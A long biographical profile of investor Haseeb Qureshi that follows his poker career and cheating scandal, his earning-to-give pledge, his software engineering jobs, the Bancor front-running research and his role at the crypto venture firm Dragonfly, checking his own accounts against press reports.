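# Haseeb Qureshi: from professional poker and software engineering to managing partner at Dragonfly

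## Who is Haseeb Qureshi, and why did he leave professional poker?

Haseeb Qureshi is an American investor and a managing partner at Dragonfly, a venture capital firm that raises funds from outside investors to buy stakes in young companies. Those companies work in crypto, meaning digital assets and the software built around them, recorded on shared ledgers called blockchains that no single party runs. Qureshi is not an AI researcher. He has an audience on AI mainly because he already had one in crypto, and because the two fields have begun to meet in AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal, such as making payments or writing code, with little human direction. Schwartz (2026), in the Fortune profile *Crypto venture firm Dragonfly closes $650 million fourth fund*, called him arguably the public face of the firm, thanks to a popular podcast and posts that travel widely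 among crypto users. The appearances Qureshi lists in *Talks* include a 2026 interview titled "Crypto's Not Made for Humans—It's for AI". His first career was in professional poker, and it ended badly.

### Fifty free dollars

In *About*, the biography on his website, Qureshi says he played his first hand of Texas hold'em at 16, at a friend's home game. He didn't know which hands beat which, and he lost all his chips. Annoyed, he read up on strategy and started playing online with a free $50 from a promotion. He began at 5c/10c tables, named for the blinds, the forced bets that open each hand. He turned the $50 into $200, then $2,000, and by the end of a year $100,000. Elsewhere on his blog, he recalls having "over $70,000" about a year after he started, when he regularly played $3/$6. A couple of good months would account for the difference, but he doesn't provide account records for either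 figure.

A climb from $50 to $100,000 is believable only if the player moves up in stakes. It means doubling the money about eleven times, and nobody does that at the smallest tables. Suppose a player wins an average of five big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands. At 5c-10c, he makes 50 cents per 100 hands and needs 20 million hands to reach $100,000. At $3/$6, with the same win rate, he makes $30 per 100 hands and needs about 330,000. When he should move up depends on how much bad luck his bankroll, the money he keeps for poker, can absorb.

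Even a good player's results vary widely. Suppose he wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 100. A common approximation puts his chance of eventually losing everything at e^(−2wB/s²), where w is his average win per 100 hands, s the standard deviation and B his bankroll, all in big blinds. With 500 big blinds, which is $50 at 5c-10c, he goes broke about 61% of the time. With 2,000 the chance is 14%, and with 4,000 it is under 2%. Careful players therefore move up only when their bankroll is large for the new stakes, and move back down when it shrinks. Moving down helps because the same money is worth more big blinds in a smaller game. Halving the stakes doubles B, which squares the probability of ruin, so a one-in-three chance becomes one in nine.

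This fits Qureshi's account. He writes that for a long stretch he won steadily at $3/$6 but lost every time he tried $5/$10, and each time he dropped back to rebuild. The method only protects a player who already has an edge. Without one (w at zero or below), he eventually goes broke however careful he is. The first $50 was also a small bankroll, and on the numbers above, most equally skilled players who started that way would have lost it, though a strong player's edge is probably bigger against beginners. The $50 was free, so he wasn't risking his own money.

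Others made similar climbs. Daniel Cates, a friend of Qureshi's and one of the best-known online players of the time, went from 25c-50c to $25-$50 games in two years by taking on the top players at each level before he moved up, according to Card Player's *Dan Jungleman Cates Having Fun On And Off The Table*.

Qureshi specialised in high-stakes heads-up no-limit hold'em, two-player Texas hold'em in which a player may bet everything he has on the table at any time. In his December 2012 essay *Seven Things Poker Taught Me*, Qureshi recalled playing several $25/$50 and $50/$100 matches at once, winning $80,000 from Prahlad Friedman, a professional he had idolised, and becoming a millionaire by 19. Full Tilt Poker, then one of the largest online poker sites, sponsored him. Besides Qureshi's own account, The Poker Practice's *Haseeb Qureshi recounts $1m Running Bet with Ashton Griffin Again* describes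 him as a former "Red Pro", Full Tilt's label for players it sponsored. He also made instructional videos and, by his own count in *Looking into the Fire* (March 2012), had coached well over a hundred players. He had dropped out of university at 20, with a year to go, to give poker more time.

### Was he in the top ten?

In his biography, Qureshi writes that at 19 he was "considered" among the ten strongest heads-up no-limit players in the world, but he doesn't say by whom. Poker has no published rating that accounts for the strength of a player's opponents, as chess does. Tracking sites, above all HighStakesDB, followed the biggest online games and added up what each screen name won or lost. Ranking players by these winnings favours those who play the most hands at the highest stakes, and it is unreliable when people play on each other's accounts, as Qureshi's circle turned out to have done.

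By earnings, he looks well short of the top. Schwartz writes that he had made "almost $2 million" by 21, over about five years. Cates won nearly $5 million on Full Tilt in 2010 alone, according to GosuGamers' *Dan 'Jungleman12' Cates, Biggest Winner of 2010, Admits Multi-Accounting*. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Qureshi's claim is about his strength in one form of the game, a year or so earlier. But nothing outside his own biography supports that claim, and he has used a softer version himself, "one of the strongest", in the speaker profile at Eventible's *Haseeb Qureshi*. A tracked record for his screen name, DogIsHead, would show what he won in the big games, but not where he ranked in skill. It seems safe to say he was a successful high-stakes professional, but the top-ten ranking is best read as his own estimate.

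The amounts of money are easier to reconcile. A million dollars at 19 is consistent with almost two million at 21, and he could still have had only about half a million left at the end of 2013, since he need not have kept everything he won. One large loss is public. Although he was usually careful with his bankroll, in early 2011 he bet that his friend Ashton Griffin, who had never run more than 22 miles in a day, could not run 70 miles in 24 hours. Griffin did it and won $285,000.

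### The Girah affair

In 2010 José Macedo, a 17-year-old Portuguese player known as "Girah", wrote to Qureshi for career advice. Qureshi says he became Macedo's mentor and then, at Macedo's request, his manager, coach and backer, together with Cates. A backer puts up a player's stakes in return for a share of the winnings.

Macedo quickly became famous because of a story that he had won $1.6 million online. Hard-Boiled Poker's *On the “Girah” Saga; or, Online Poker Tied Up in a Knot* (2011) pointed out that nobody had corroborated it, and the graph Macedo posted showed neither screen names nor sites. Qureshi and Cates vouched for the results on the forum Two Plus Two. The online poker room Lock Poker made Macedo one of its sponsored professionals, and the trade magazine Card Player ran a profile of him on 7 April 2011, according to the news list on its *Jose Macedo* page.

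That same month Macedo won a Lock Poker contest by earning $104,000 at its tables. Lock then disqualified him. According to GosuGamers' *Jose 'Girahh' Macedo Disqualified from Lock Poker Challenge*, Lock's audit had found that a second computer had logged in and played from his account.

The cheating came out in August. Macedo belonged to a Skype group in which high-stakes players discussed strategy. According to Card Player's *Portuguese Poker Prodigy Dropped From LockPoker*, he encouraged members to play against "Sauron1989", who was Macedo himself, and looked at their private hole cards while they played, supposedly to help them. He had taken $30,000. He admitted it, apologised and offered to repay the money plus another $30,000, and Lock ended his contract.

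By his own account, Qureshi found out one night that month and confronted Macedo, who fled. He then told the victims what had happened, but asked them to keep it from the public because exposure would end Macedo's career. They went public anyway and disclosed his request. When this caused anger, Qureshi lied about the extent of his relationship with Macedo. His own 2013 press release, AMW Group's *Former poker pro Haseeb Qureshi starts over with charitable donations*, says he lied "repeatedly".

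The poker press of the time had a longer list. Drawing on an interview he gave to Bluff Magazine and on his blog, GosuGamers' *Jose 'Girah' Macedo Backer Haseeb Qureshi Admits Guilt and Retires In Shame* reported that Qureshi admitted the following:

- He had moved $100,000 to Macedo by "chip dumping", which is losing to someone on purpose, and he had done it during the Lock contest, where it affected the result.
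- He was the person who had played on Macedo's account and got him disqualified.
- He had written and edited forum posts that appeared under Macedo's name.
- He had acted as Macedo's informal agent, and had lied on the forums when the story broke.

The dump was $100,000 and Macedo's winning total was $104,000, so it is hard to know how much of his victory came from genuine play. Qureshi's biography omits the first three items and describes the lies only as lies about his history with Macedo. Someone who read only the biography would think Qureshi had covered for a cheat, and would not learn that he had broken the rules himself.

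Most of this evidence comes from confessions, usually made after a denial. Cates did the same a few days later. He first denied playing on Macedo's account and on two of Qureshi's, then asked for a second interview and admitted it. Qureshi had earlier tried to take the blame for him. Lock's audit is the main independent finding, and the company was slow to add to it. It kept quiet while forum members investigated, as GosuGamers complained in *Lock Poker Taking Legal Action Against Jose Macedo*.

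Qureshi denied knowing that Macedo was looking at other players' cards or had invented his results, and GosuGamers reported no evidence that he knew. He told Bluff that he had trusted the results because faking them was so rare in poker. Hard-Boiled Poker was skeptical, and wondered how someone who had just admitted to so much deception could believe that or expect anyone else to. The question is fair, but doubts about his honesty don't show that he was knowingly involved in the theft.

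His later apology is more open to challenge. In his November 2012 post *The Crime and the Scaffold*, Qureshi wrote that he had contacted the people he felt he had wronged, and he apologised to the poker community as a whole. But he maintained that he was the only one involved who "hadn't actually directly cheated anyone", which the runner-up in the Lock contest might dispute. He also expected to be answering for the affair at 25, 30 and 40, and he was right that it would follow him. ChainCatcher's *Haseeb Qureshi Poker Scandal* (2026), an unsigned and hostile item on a crypto news site, retold it as a warning to Dragonfly's investors.

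### Why he left

CardRunners, a training site where he was a leading instructor, fired him. Qureshi writes of losing "sponsorships", but CardRunners is the only company that the 2011 reports name. The poker business was already shrinking for American professionals before the scandal began. In April 2011, on a day that players call Black Friday, American prosecutors moved against the largest online poker sites. By the time of the scandal, Full Tilt was in deep trouble, and Cates alone had around $6 million stuck there.

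He had also wanted to quit for some time. At 30, Qureshi described himself as having been "deeply unhappy" in 2010, and according to his biography, he nearly quit more than once before friends talked him out of it. The only reason Schwartz's profile gives for his leaving is that he realised he didn't want to make the game his life. That is probably true, but he had felt that way for a good while and kept playing. He stopped in August 2011, when his reputation collapsed, so the scandal must have been the main reason he quit when he did.

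To make sure he stayed away, he bet a friend that he would never go back. Schwartz puts the penalty at $100,000, but *Reprise*, Qureshi's blog post from the spring of 2012, puts it at $50,000, payable if he ever became a professional again. The $50,000 figure is probably the better one for the original bet, because he wrote it down within a year of quitting, though the two of them may have raised the stake later. He knew he could still make money at poker, and either penalty would have taken away much of the reason to try.

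He travelled around Europe for some months, went home to Texas to finish his degree, and coached players on the mental side of the game for $125 an hour. He also wrote *How to Be a Poker Player: The Philosophy of Poker*, which covers strategy, psychology and how to live as a professional. It grew out of *To the Young Professional Poker Player*, a 2011 post from Budapest in which he asked himself what in his career had been worth anything and settled on the teaching. The book came out in December 2013, and he says it was Amazon's best-selling poker book for almost half a year. In the first lesson of his 2012 essay, Qureshi argued that people mostly sit down in games they expect to beat, yet every game has losers, so at almost every table somebody is wrong about himself and can't tell. He concluded that he should distrust his own sense of whether he was winning.

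He announced the book together with something stranger. He had about $500,000 left from poker, and Qureshi, in *Starting Over*, said he was giving all of it away except $10,000 to live on. Charities got $75,000:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous Cultural Conservation Society | $20,000 | Farming education for Maasai communities in Kenya |
| The Simama Project | $20,000 | Secondary-school scholarships for seven Kenyan children |
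| charity: water | $20,000 | Six wells in Dadu, Pakistan |
| GiveDirectly | $15,000 | Cash for poor households in Kenya and Uganda |

He posted receipts for all four. The rest, including his property, went to his parents for their retirement, so charity's share was about 15%.

Some readers called the donations a publicity stunt for the book. Qureshi replied in *What Ithacas Mean* that he had deliberately timed the two together and saw nothing to hide in that, but that giving up hundreds of thousands of dollars to sell a few thousand dollars' worth of books would be a stupid trade. He is surely right about the money, even if a man with a ruined reputation had more to gain from the gesture than book sales. He had picked the charities himself, preferring small ones because he thought the big ones spent too much on marketing and fundraising. Within months he came across effective altruism, a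 movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and started to think about giving quite differently.

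## How did he become a software engineer, and what took him into crypto?

In 2014 Qureshi came across the case for earning to give, which means choosing a well-paid career to donate a large part of the income. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, had argued that some people can do more good this way than by working for a charity themselves. His reasoning was roughly that one good salary can pay for several charity workers. He also argued that if you turn down a charity job, the charity will probably hire someone nearly as good, whereas whoever takes your place in finance or technology will probably keep the money.

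Qureshi found this "uncomfortable and weird" but says he couldn't refute it, and he wondered who would do it if a smart, healthy person in a rich country wouldn't. But the argument is weak where charities need good staff more than money, and it fails if the donor loses interest. He later encountered both problems. In early 2017, he wrote in *2016 donations and some thoughts on the "Muslim Ban"* that effective altruism had a big talent gap. By the end of that year, he wrote in *Yearly donations, and why you should give now, not later* (2017), he had met enough former earners-to-give to worry about becoming one. His remedy was to give every year so that it became a habit.

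He chose technology because of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers. Its guide to tech entrepreneurship persuaded him that the field would suit someone comfortable with risk. His degree was in English and philosophy and his work experience was mostly in poker, so he looked for a coding school.

### A third of his income

Qureshi pledged to give 33% of his pre-tax income to charity each year, starting with his first technology job in June 2015. He published the first year's amounts in *My First Year Earning-to-Give* and also published the amounts for the next two years.

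| Year | Total | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $21,200 | Half to the Centre for Effective Altruism's outreach team, a quarter each to the Against Malaria Foundation and .impact, a grassroots effective altruism group |
| 2016 | $50,600 | Half to 80,000 Hours, a quarter each to the Against Malaria Foundation and .impact |
| 2017 | $45,370 | Three quarters to a fund for AI safety, a quarter to the Against Malaria Foundation |
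| 2018 | Not published | 80% to the Long-Term Future Fund, 20% to a network of local effective altruism groups |

The 2017 gift is an early sign of his interest in AI. He put $34,030 into a fund for his friend Alex Flint, who has a doctorate in computer vision, to pass on to an AI safety charity. Qureshi said he didn't know the charities well enough to choose one himself. He wrote that AI was likely to spread through the world's infrastructure faster than people learned to make it safe, and that safety research was badly underfunded.

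In *2019 goals, 2018 donations*, Qureshi kept his 33% pledge but stopped disclosing the amounts, because revealing pay in a small industry can have social and political repercussions. By then he was a partner at an investment fund. He writes in his biography that fund pay makes the pledge "a lot more complicated", because more of it comes in forms other than salary and he has to reinvest some of it. He says the end result will be the same. His 2017 argument for giving now rather than later had made an exception for gamblers, day traders and investors, who need their capital to make more, and within about a year he was an investor himself.

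### App Academy

In April 2015 Qureshi moved to San Francisco for a 12-week course at App Academy, a coding school that, by his account, took fewer than 5% of applicants. He had crammed the programming language Ruby for two weeks to pass the interviews. The fee was 18% of his first year's salary.

He worked from nine in the morning to midnight, seven days a week. Qureshi writes in *My first job-job* that after eight weeks Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder, told him he was the best student in a class of about 40 and asked him to teach. He skipped the last quarter of the course and started on 1 June. In August the chief executive offered to make him Head Instructor. He declined because he wanted to help build the company, and became Director of Product instead.

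Qureshi had only two months of full-time programming experience when he started teaching it, and most of the praise comes from Qureshi himself. But Ruggeri later recommended him to a friend at Airbnb, which he is unlikely to have done for a mediocre programmer. Qureshi also took over the school's algorithms course, 15 two-hour lectures on topics that technology companies often ask about in interviews. By the time he interviewed for jobs himself, he had spent months teaching that material.

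### Forty rejections and eight offers

By Christmas his job had shifted towards business, and he felt he had stopped learning. In *Farewell, App Academy. Hello, Airbnb. (Part I)*, Qureshi describes sending more than 20 applications without getting a technical interview. Former students then referred him to four companies, with the same result. The genetics company 23andMe did interview him, and he thought he had done brilliantly, but it hired someone else.

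According to his biography, more than 40 companies rejected him before he got any interview, but in the posts he wrote at the time, he got an interview with 23andMe after about 25 rejections. Forty is more likely the total number of rejections for his whole job search.

In his advice to other job-seekers, which NextShark's *Man Who Hustled Airbnb For a $250,000 Salary Reveals How to Dominate* covered, Qureshi imagined someone with a 4% chance of an offer from each application. The chance of 50 straight failures is 0.96^50, or about 13%, which leaves about an 87% chance of at least one offer. This is a good reason to keep applying, but the calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, and they often aren't, because the same CV goes to every company. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all recruiters reject the CV and a 50% chance that they find it acceptable, in which case each application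 has an 8% chance of an offer. The average is still 4%, but the chance of at least one offer from 50 applications falls to about 49%. Someone in that position should change the CV or find another way to reach employers.

None of Qureshi's job offers came from an ordinary application. The recruiting start-up TripleByte, which tested programmers without looking at their credentials, introduced him to the payroll company Gusto after he passed its test, and then offered him a job itself. Yelp, where a friend had referred him, made the first offer. He told every other company he was talking to, and recruiters who had ignored him began to hurry, even more so after Google made an offer. In *Farewell, App Academy. Hello, Airbnb. (Part II)*, Qureshi counts eight offers from 12 on-site interviews: Airbnb, Google (for its YouTube division), Uber, Twitch, Yelp, Stripe, Gusto and TripleByte.

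### How he negotiated

In a guide he later wrote for freeCodeCamp, Qureshi compares hiring to a secret auction in which the employer is a bidder who wants to see the other bids. A candidate with an $85,000 offer who asks for $90,000 has told the company exactly what it would take to sign him, and it will not pay more. So he advises candidates to stay enthusiastic, keep information to themselves, ask for time, and try to have as many offers as possible open at once.

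He also defends companies that pursue candidates who already have other offers. He argues that an interview is a poor test of how someone will do the job, so several successful interviews are better evidence than one. This is reasonable if the companies judge independently, but eight offers are weaker evidence if each company was partly swayed by the previous one's offer. Qureshi accepts that companies overvalue famous names.

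Yelp's offer rose from $122,500 a year to $180,000, counting stock, and Google's from about $162,000 to $211,000. Airbnb opened at $220,000. Qureshi had no higher offer, and Airbnb knew it, but he told the recruiter he would sign for $250,000. That afternoon she offered him a $130,000 salary, a $25,000 signing bonus and $95,000 a year in stock.

NextShark's headline is therefore wrong about the salary, which was a little over half the total. Airbnb was still private, so he couldn't readily sell its stock, whereas he could have sold Google's. The figures fit his 2016 donations, which imply an income of about $153,000 excluding stock. That is about what he would have earned from a few months at App Academy and the rest of the year at Airbnb.

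### The reaction

Qureshi said he published his pay mainly because employers know far more than candidates about what others earn, and because he wanted to encourage people to donate by being open about his own income and donations. The post went viral. Business Insider retold the negotiation step by step, and other outlets presented him as a wily former poker player who had conned the technology giants.

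He disliked that, and in an update on 25 April 2016 he pointed out that nobody can charm his way through eight software engineering interviews. He said the lesson was to get good first and worry about negotiating later. He did have to pass the interviews, but by his own figures, negotiating also added about $30,700 to the average offer he negotiated.

Many readers thought Airbnb would fire him. He replied that since 1935 American law had protected workers who discuss their pay, and that secrecy can hide discrimination. Airbnb kept him. Luba Yudasina, who met him at the company and interviewed him for her podcast in 2026, says in her notes that the post made him "the most controversial new hire at Airbnb". She also lists a "culture mismatch" among the topics they discussed. Her account is better evidence than his would be because she was there, though podcast notes are written to attract listeners.

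### Fighting fraud at Airbnb

Airbnb put him on its anti-fraud team, where he worked on payments. He says he learned about security, distributed systems and "machine learning in adversarial environments". A fraud model learns from past payments which patterns tend to go with, for example, stolen cards, and uses them to score new payments. Unlike most things people predict, fraudsters react to the prediction. When a model blocks one pattern, they try others until something gets through, and the old data becomes a worse guide. The company also loses information when it blocks a payment, because it may never learn whether that payment was honest.

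Qureshi spent little more than a year doing engineering work on one machine learning problem before he had an audience for his opinions on AI.

The job also gave him a low opinion of the payment system. He saw layers of old, badly designed software and concluded that it was "due for a rewrite". He credits this in large part for his interest in crypto. This is an incomplete argument for blockchains. Card payments are messy partly because banks can reverse them, which protects customers when someone steals their details. Blockchain payments generally can't be reversed, even when a thief makes them.

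Qureshi also had career reasons for going into crypto. In *The authoritative guide to blockchain development*, he told programmers that the field was young enough for a newcomer to become a world-class expert within a few years. Universities weren't yet training people for it, and companies couldn't hire fast enough. He compared starting then to starting in deep learning in the late 2000s. He also called blockchain "massively overvalued" and said a crash was certainly coming, and prices did fall heavily in 2018.

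### The Bancor flaw

Qureshi left Airbnb in June 2017 to work on crypto full-time. His first public work was on Bancor, an exchange that had just raised about $150 million. Bancor ran on Ethereum as a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain to carry out the terms of an agreement automatically. The contract held a reserve of ether, Ethereum's currency, and anyone could buy Bancor's token from it or sell the token back. A formula set the price, raising it after each purchase and lowering it after each sale.

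The trouble was that everyone could see an order before it went through. Transactions waited in a public queue for about 20 seconds, until a miner, one of the operators who added new blocks to the chain, included them. Miners generally put the transactions with the highest fees first. That allowed an attack called front-running:

1. The attacker watches the queue for a large order to buy the token.
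2. He sends his own order with a higher fee, so that it goes through first, at the old price.
3. The large order goes through and pushes the price up.
4. He sells at the new price.

The profit comes from the person who placed the large order and paid more than he should have. An order that is small compared with the reserve raises the price by roughly its size divided by the reserve. Bancor held about 70,000 ether, so an order for 700 ether moved the price by 1%, and someone who bought just ahead of it made about 1% before fees.

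Ivan Bogatyy, a software engineer at Google Research, tried front-running a real trade with about 150 lines of code. He put 100 ether in front of an order for 350. The formula predicted a gain of 0.5% and he made 0.477%, or about $150 after fees, which he gave back to the trader. He calculated that front-running every order of at least 100 ether in July and August would have returned about 117%. That figure assumes no competing attackers, who would have bid up the fees.

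Qureshi writes that he began his crypto career "by publishing a security vulnerability" in Bancor, work he shared with two others. Bogatyy, who wrote the article and carried out the attack, says the project began as a collaboration with Qureshi and the engineer Preethi Kasireddy at a training camp for Ethereum researchers. He says Qureshi helped rewrite the article and spent a month discussing fixes with Bancor. CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language crypto news site, dates the publication to 10 October 2017 and credits all three.

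They were not the first to report the flaw either. Emin Gün Sirer and Phil Daian had described it on 19 June, in Hacking Distributed's *Bancor Is Flawed* (2017). They noted, in a single sentence, that ordinary users could front-run by paying higher fees. Bogatyy credits the earlier researchers with showing that miners could front-run, and presents the attack by ordinary users as a step further. Bogatyy, Qureshi and Kasireddy added proof that this attack worked and an estimate of what it was worth.

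Bancor's first fix was a web page that set a minimum return for each trade and cancelled the trade if the price had moved too far. It also planned to cap fees so that ordinary users couldn't outbid each other for position. Neither would stop miners, who choose the order of transactions. Front-running continued, and Bancor eventually hired one of the front-runners to help find a solution, according to The Block's *Bancor had a front-running problem, so it hired one of the manipulators*. The problem also went well beyond Bancor. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) documented a growing number of trading bots exploiting decentralised exchanges, which run on blockchains without a central operator.

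### Earn.com and the stablecoin startup

Accounts of what he did next differ. Schwartz writes that Qureshi left Airbnb to start a stablecoin company in 2017, and leaves out Earn.com altogether. Qureshi puts Bancor first, then Earn.com, then the startup. His order fits the other evidence better:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Leaves Airbnb and spends a few months without a job |
| 10 October 2017 | Bogatyy publishes the Bancor research |
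| Late 2017 | Works as an engineer at Earn.com |
| Probably early 2018 | Co-founds the stablecoin startup |
| 2018 | Shelves it and becomes an investor |

Qureshi's work in the last months of 2017 is the least certain part of this period. In his donations post that December, he said he had "seriously considered starting a company" at various points in the year, which suggests he hadn't yet done so. He also blamed his lower giving on a few months out of work after Airbnb, so he had presumably found a job by then. A year later he wrote that he had been doing software engineering in 2017. Schwartz probably shortened the story, though Qureshi may well have been planning the company when he left Airbnb.

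Earn.com, run by Balaji Srinivasan, let people earn bitcoin by doing small jobs such as answering messages. According to IQ.wiki's profile of Qureshi, he helped move the company's software from Bitcoin to Ethereum. Coinbase, the American crypto exchange, bought Earn.com in April 2018 and made Srinivasan its first chief technology officer, as Hackett reported in *Coinbase Buys Bitcoin Startup Earn.com, Hires CEO as Chief Technology Officer* (2018). Qureshi usually mentions the sale when he lists the job, though going by the dates above, he had probably left before it happened.

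A stablecoin is a crypto token designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. It is meant to be as convenient as Bitcoin, without the price swings that make most people unwilling to be paid in it. On Complex Systems' *Taking stablecoins seriously, with Haseeb Qureshi*, he recalled that people used to call stablecoins the holy grail of crypto, an asset that anyone could trade instantly, anywhere, at any hour. His startup was building a centralised stablecoin. The company behind this kind of token typically keeps dollars in reserve and promises to exchange each token for a dollar, so holders have to trust the company and its bank.

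By his account, several exchanges wanted to buy the startup to issue their own stablecoins. This was before USDC, which became the second-largest stablecoin. Industry demand for stablecoins turned out to be strong, but he never launched his. While weighing the offers, he asked the investor Naval Ravikant for advice, and Ravikant invited him to join the crypto fund MetaStable Capital instead.

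## How did he become an investor, and what does he do at Dragonfly?

Ravikant, who had co-founded MetaStable in 2014, persuaded him by comparing a founder to a grain of sand in the ocean, fighting to reach the shore, and an investor to someone on the beach betting on which waves will make it. Qureshi knew so little about investing that his reading in the first week included *Hedge Funds for Dummies*. Ravikant told him he could learn the terminology and the pricing, but nobody could teach him judgment. Qureshi joined in 2018 as a general partner, one of the people who make a fund's investment decisions.

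MetaStable was one of the oldest crypto hedge funds. Fortune (2017) reported that it had $69 million in June 2017, after its portfolio more than doubled in one month. Schwartz describes it as a $500 million fund by the time Qureshi arrived. Its backers included the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia.

In his biography, Qureshi lists Avalanche, NEAR Protocol, Starkware and Filecoin among the early investments "we made" there. CoinMarketCap's author profile, *Haseeb Qureshi, writer*, says he led the investments in Avalanche, NEAR and Starkware, and lists Algorand in place of Filecoin. The biography's more modest claim is safer, because he was new to the work and stayed for about a year at most.

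In August 2022 Dragonfly acquired MetaStable, where Qureshi had previously worked and which then managed over $400 million, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Venture Company Dragonfly Buys Hedge Fund, Rebrands* (2022). Neither side disclosed the price, and the amount managed is a poor guide to it because that money belonged to MetaStable's investors. Crypto prices had crashed that spring, and Qureshi said that while traditional funds were leaving the market, Dragonfly was "going deeper".

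### Who founded Dragonfly?

Qureshi writes that he met Bo Feng, a Chinese venture capitalist and a big investor in MetaStable, and that they set out together to build Dragonfly. He gives the same account in *How to Build a VC Firm* (February 2026), explaining that because Feng was in Asia and he was in the US, they would help founders on each side of the Pacific enter the other side's markets. Some profiles, including one on the crypto news site The Big Whale, go further and say that he co-founded the firm with Feng.

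But Dragonfly already existed. When Dragonfly Capital Partners (2018) announced its launch that October, it named two founders, Feng and Alexander Pack, who had been investing in crypto for Bain Capital Ventures. They already had $100 million, more than 20 investments, and the plan to connect East and West, with Pack as the American half. Schwartz writes that Qureshi joined in 2019, a few months after the firm began, and even The Big Whale dates his job there to January 2019.

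Qureshi's own account of how he was hired points the same way. He told Schwartz that he set three conditions:

- Dragonfly would stop investing in other funds.
- It would lead more deals. The lead investor in a funding round negotiates the price and usually takes the largest share, and the others accept its terms.
- It would build a technical team.

Asking the firm to stop doing something implies that it had already started. Feng agreed to all three requests, and Qureshi calls this "the birth of modern Dragonfly", which seems fair because he remade the firm that Feng and Pack had founded. One of his first moves was to hire Tom Schmidt, then head of product at the decentralised exchange 0x and now a general partner at Dragonfly. Qureshi doesn't mention Pack in either of his written accounts.

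The first condition can't have suited Pack, who had set up Bain Capital Ventures' practice of investing in other funds and had presented such investments as part of Dragonfly's purpose. He stepped down in April 2020. In a letter quoted in CoinDesk's *Dragonfly Capital Managing Partner Alexander Pack Steps Down* (2020), the firm told its investors that there was "a difference in vision" and that Pack would stay on part-time to look after one of the early funds. Qureshi told CoinDesk that the split "could not be more amicable".

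By 2026 everyone was a little more open about the break. Qureshi told Schwartz that from the second fund onwards they had wanted totally different things. Pack called the first fund a "tremendous success" but said that he and Feng were "very different culturally", and that he had spent a few months helping to hire and train his replacements. Schmidt attributed the break to personality, in language that Schwartz calls "more colorful". None of them says exactly what they disagreed about. A disagreement over whether to keep investing in other funds would fit their accounts, but that is a guess.

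### Four funds

| Fund | Date | Size | Crypto market at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | October 2018 | About $100 million | Falling |
| Second | Late 2020 | $225 million | Rising |
| Third | April 2022 | $650 million | Weeks before a crash |
| Fourth | February 2026 | $650 million | Falling |

The fund sizes come from Schwartz and the firm's announcements. Blockworks' *Crypto Venture Firm Dragonfly Acquires Hedge Fund Backed By A16z, Sequoia* gives the second fund's size as $250 million and its closing year as 2021.

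Dragonfly had to leave mainland China between its first two funds. Its back office was in Beijing, largely because of Feng, and when the Chinese government cracked down on crypto, the firm moved its Asian operations to Singapore. It still has staff there, though Schmidt says the region has fewer new companies to invest in than it used to.

Qureshi advises fund managers to raise money when markets are hot and spend it when prices are low. Dragonfly did this almost perfectly with its third fund. It sought $500 million and raised $650 million from investors including KKR, Tiger Global and Ivy League endowments, according to Blockworks' *Dragonfly Capital’s Latest Crypto Fund Aims to Invest From ‘Seed to Exit’*. Then the stablecoin project Terra collapsed, which brought down the crypto market. Rob Hadick, a general partner who came from the hedge fund GoldenTree, says Dragonfly still had $500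 million to invest when he started that November.

In the announcement reproduced in Cooley's *Dragonfly Capital Closes $650 Million Venture Fund* (2022), Qureshi promised to "double down" on several areas, including crypto games and NFTs, which are tokens that stand for a unique item such as a picture. In 2026 he listed NFT issuers and games that pay their players among the "stupid trends" of crypto, and said some of Dragonfly's best moments came from avoiding the most famous examples. He also declared that "non-financial crypto has failed", as *Dragonfly’s $650M Fund Signals Narrower Bet on Financial Crypto* (2026) reported. He may well have turned those deals down, but it would be generous to credit him with foresight, because he had publicly promised to back such companies and the crash may have kept him from backing more of them.

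The fourth fund took much longer to raise. According to Crypto Valley Journal, Dragonfly had raised $250 million by September 2024, about 17 months before the fund closed.

The four funds add up to about $1.6 billion, but Qureshi says Dragonfly manages about $4 billion. Most of the difference presumably comes from gains on its holdings, plus whatever remains of MetaStable. Public records showed more than $3 billion in August 2022, so the total has grown by only about $1 billion since then, and the new fund may account for $650 million of that.

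This doesn't mean the firm has done badly. Weiss (2026), in *Top crypto VCs like Paradigm and a16z see portfolio values shrink*, points out that assets under management are a poor measure of a venture fund, because a good fund sells its stakes and returns the money to its investors. By his count, Haun Ventures was the only leading crypto firm whose assets grew in 2025. A better measure is DPI, the cash a fund has returned for each dollar its investors paid in. Weiss cites a DPI of 5.4 for Andreessen Horowitz's first crypto fund. There seems to be no public figure for any of Dragonfly's funds, so outsiders can't check Qureshi's claims that the firm has "outperformed" and is in the top three "by my lights".

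### Ethena, Polymarket and Tornado Cash

Dragonfly's best-known investment is Ethena, which issues a synthetic dollar. Ethena backs it by holding crypto and selling futures contracts on the same amount, rather than by keeping dollars in a bank. If $100 of ether falls by 10%, the ether loses $10 and the futures gain $10, so the total stays near $100. Traders who bet on rising prices usually pay sellers such as Ethena, and these payments provide much of the yield. That income stops when the payments reverse, and Ethena could lose money if an exchange it trades on failed.

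Guy Young, Ethena's founder, was looking for money soon after Terra failed, and he told Schwartz that most investors called the idea "insane". But Terra's coin had depended on a second token that the project issued itself, and both collapsed when people lost confidence. Ethena's coin was backed by assets that had their own market. Dragonfly saw the difference and in 2023 led the $6 million seed round, a company's first substantial round of funding. By February 2026, about $6.3 billion of the coins were in circulation. Customers own those coins, so the figure reflects Ethena's popularity rather than the value of Dragonfly's stake.

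Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. In 2020, when most investors were turning down its founder, Shayne Coplan, Dragonfly liked him and nearly became the first investor in the seed round. But the crypto fund Polychain offered better terms, and Dragonfly decided not to match them. Qureshi calls this "a massive miss". Losing to Polychain must have stung, since he writes that Dragonfly's whole ambition in its early days was to beat that fund, whose founder, Olaf Carlson-Wee, had put money into Dragonfly's first fund. Dragonfly invested in Polymarket in 2024, in a later round and presumably at a much higher price.

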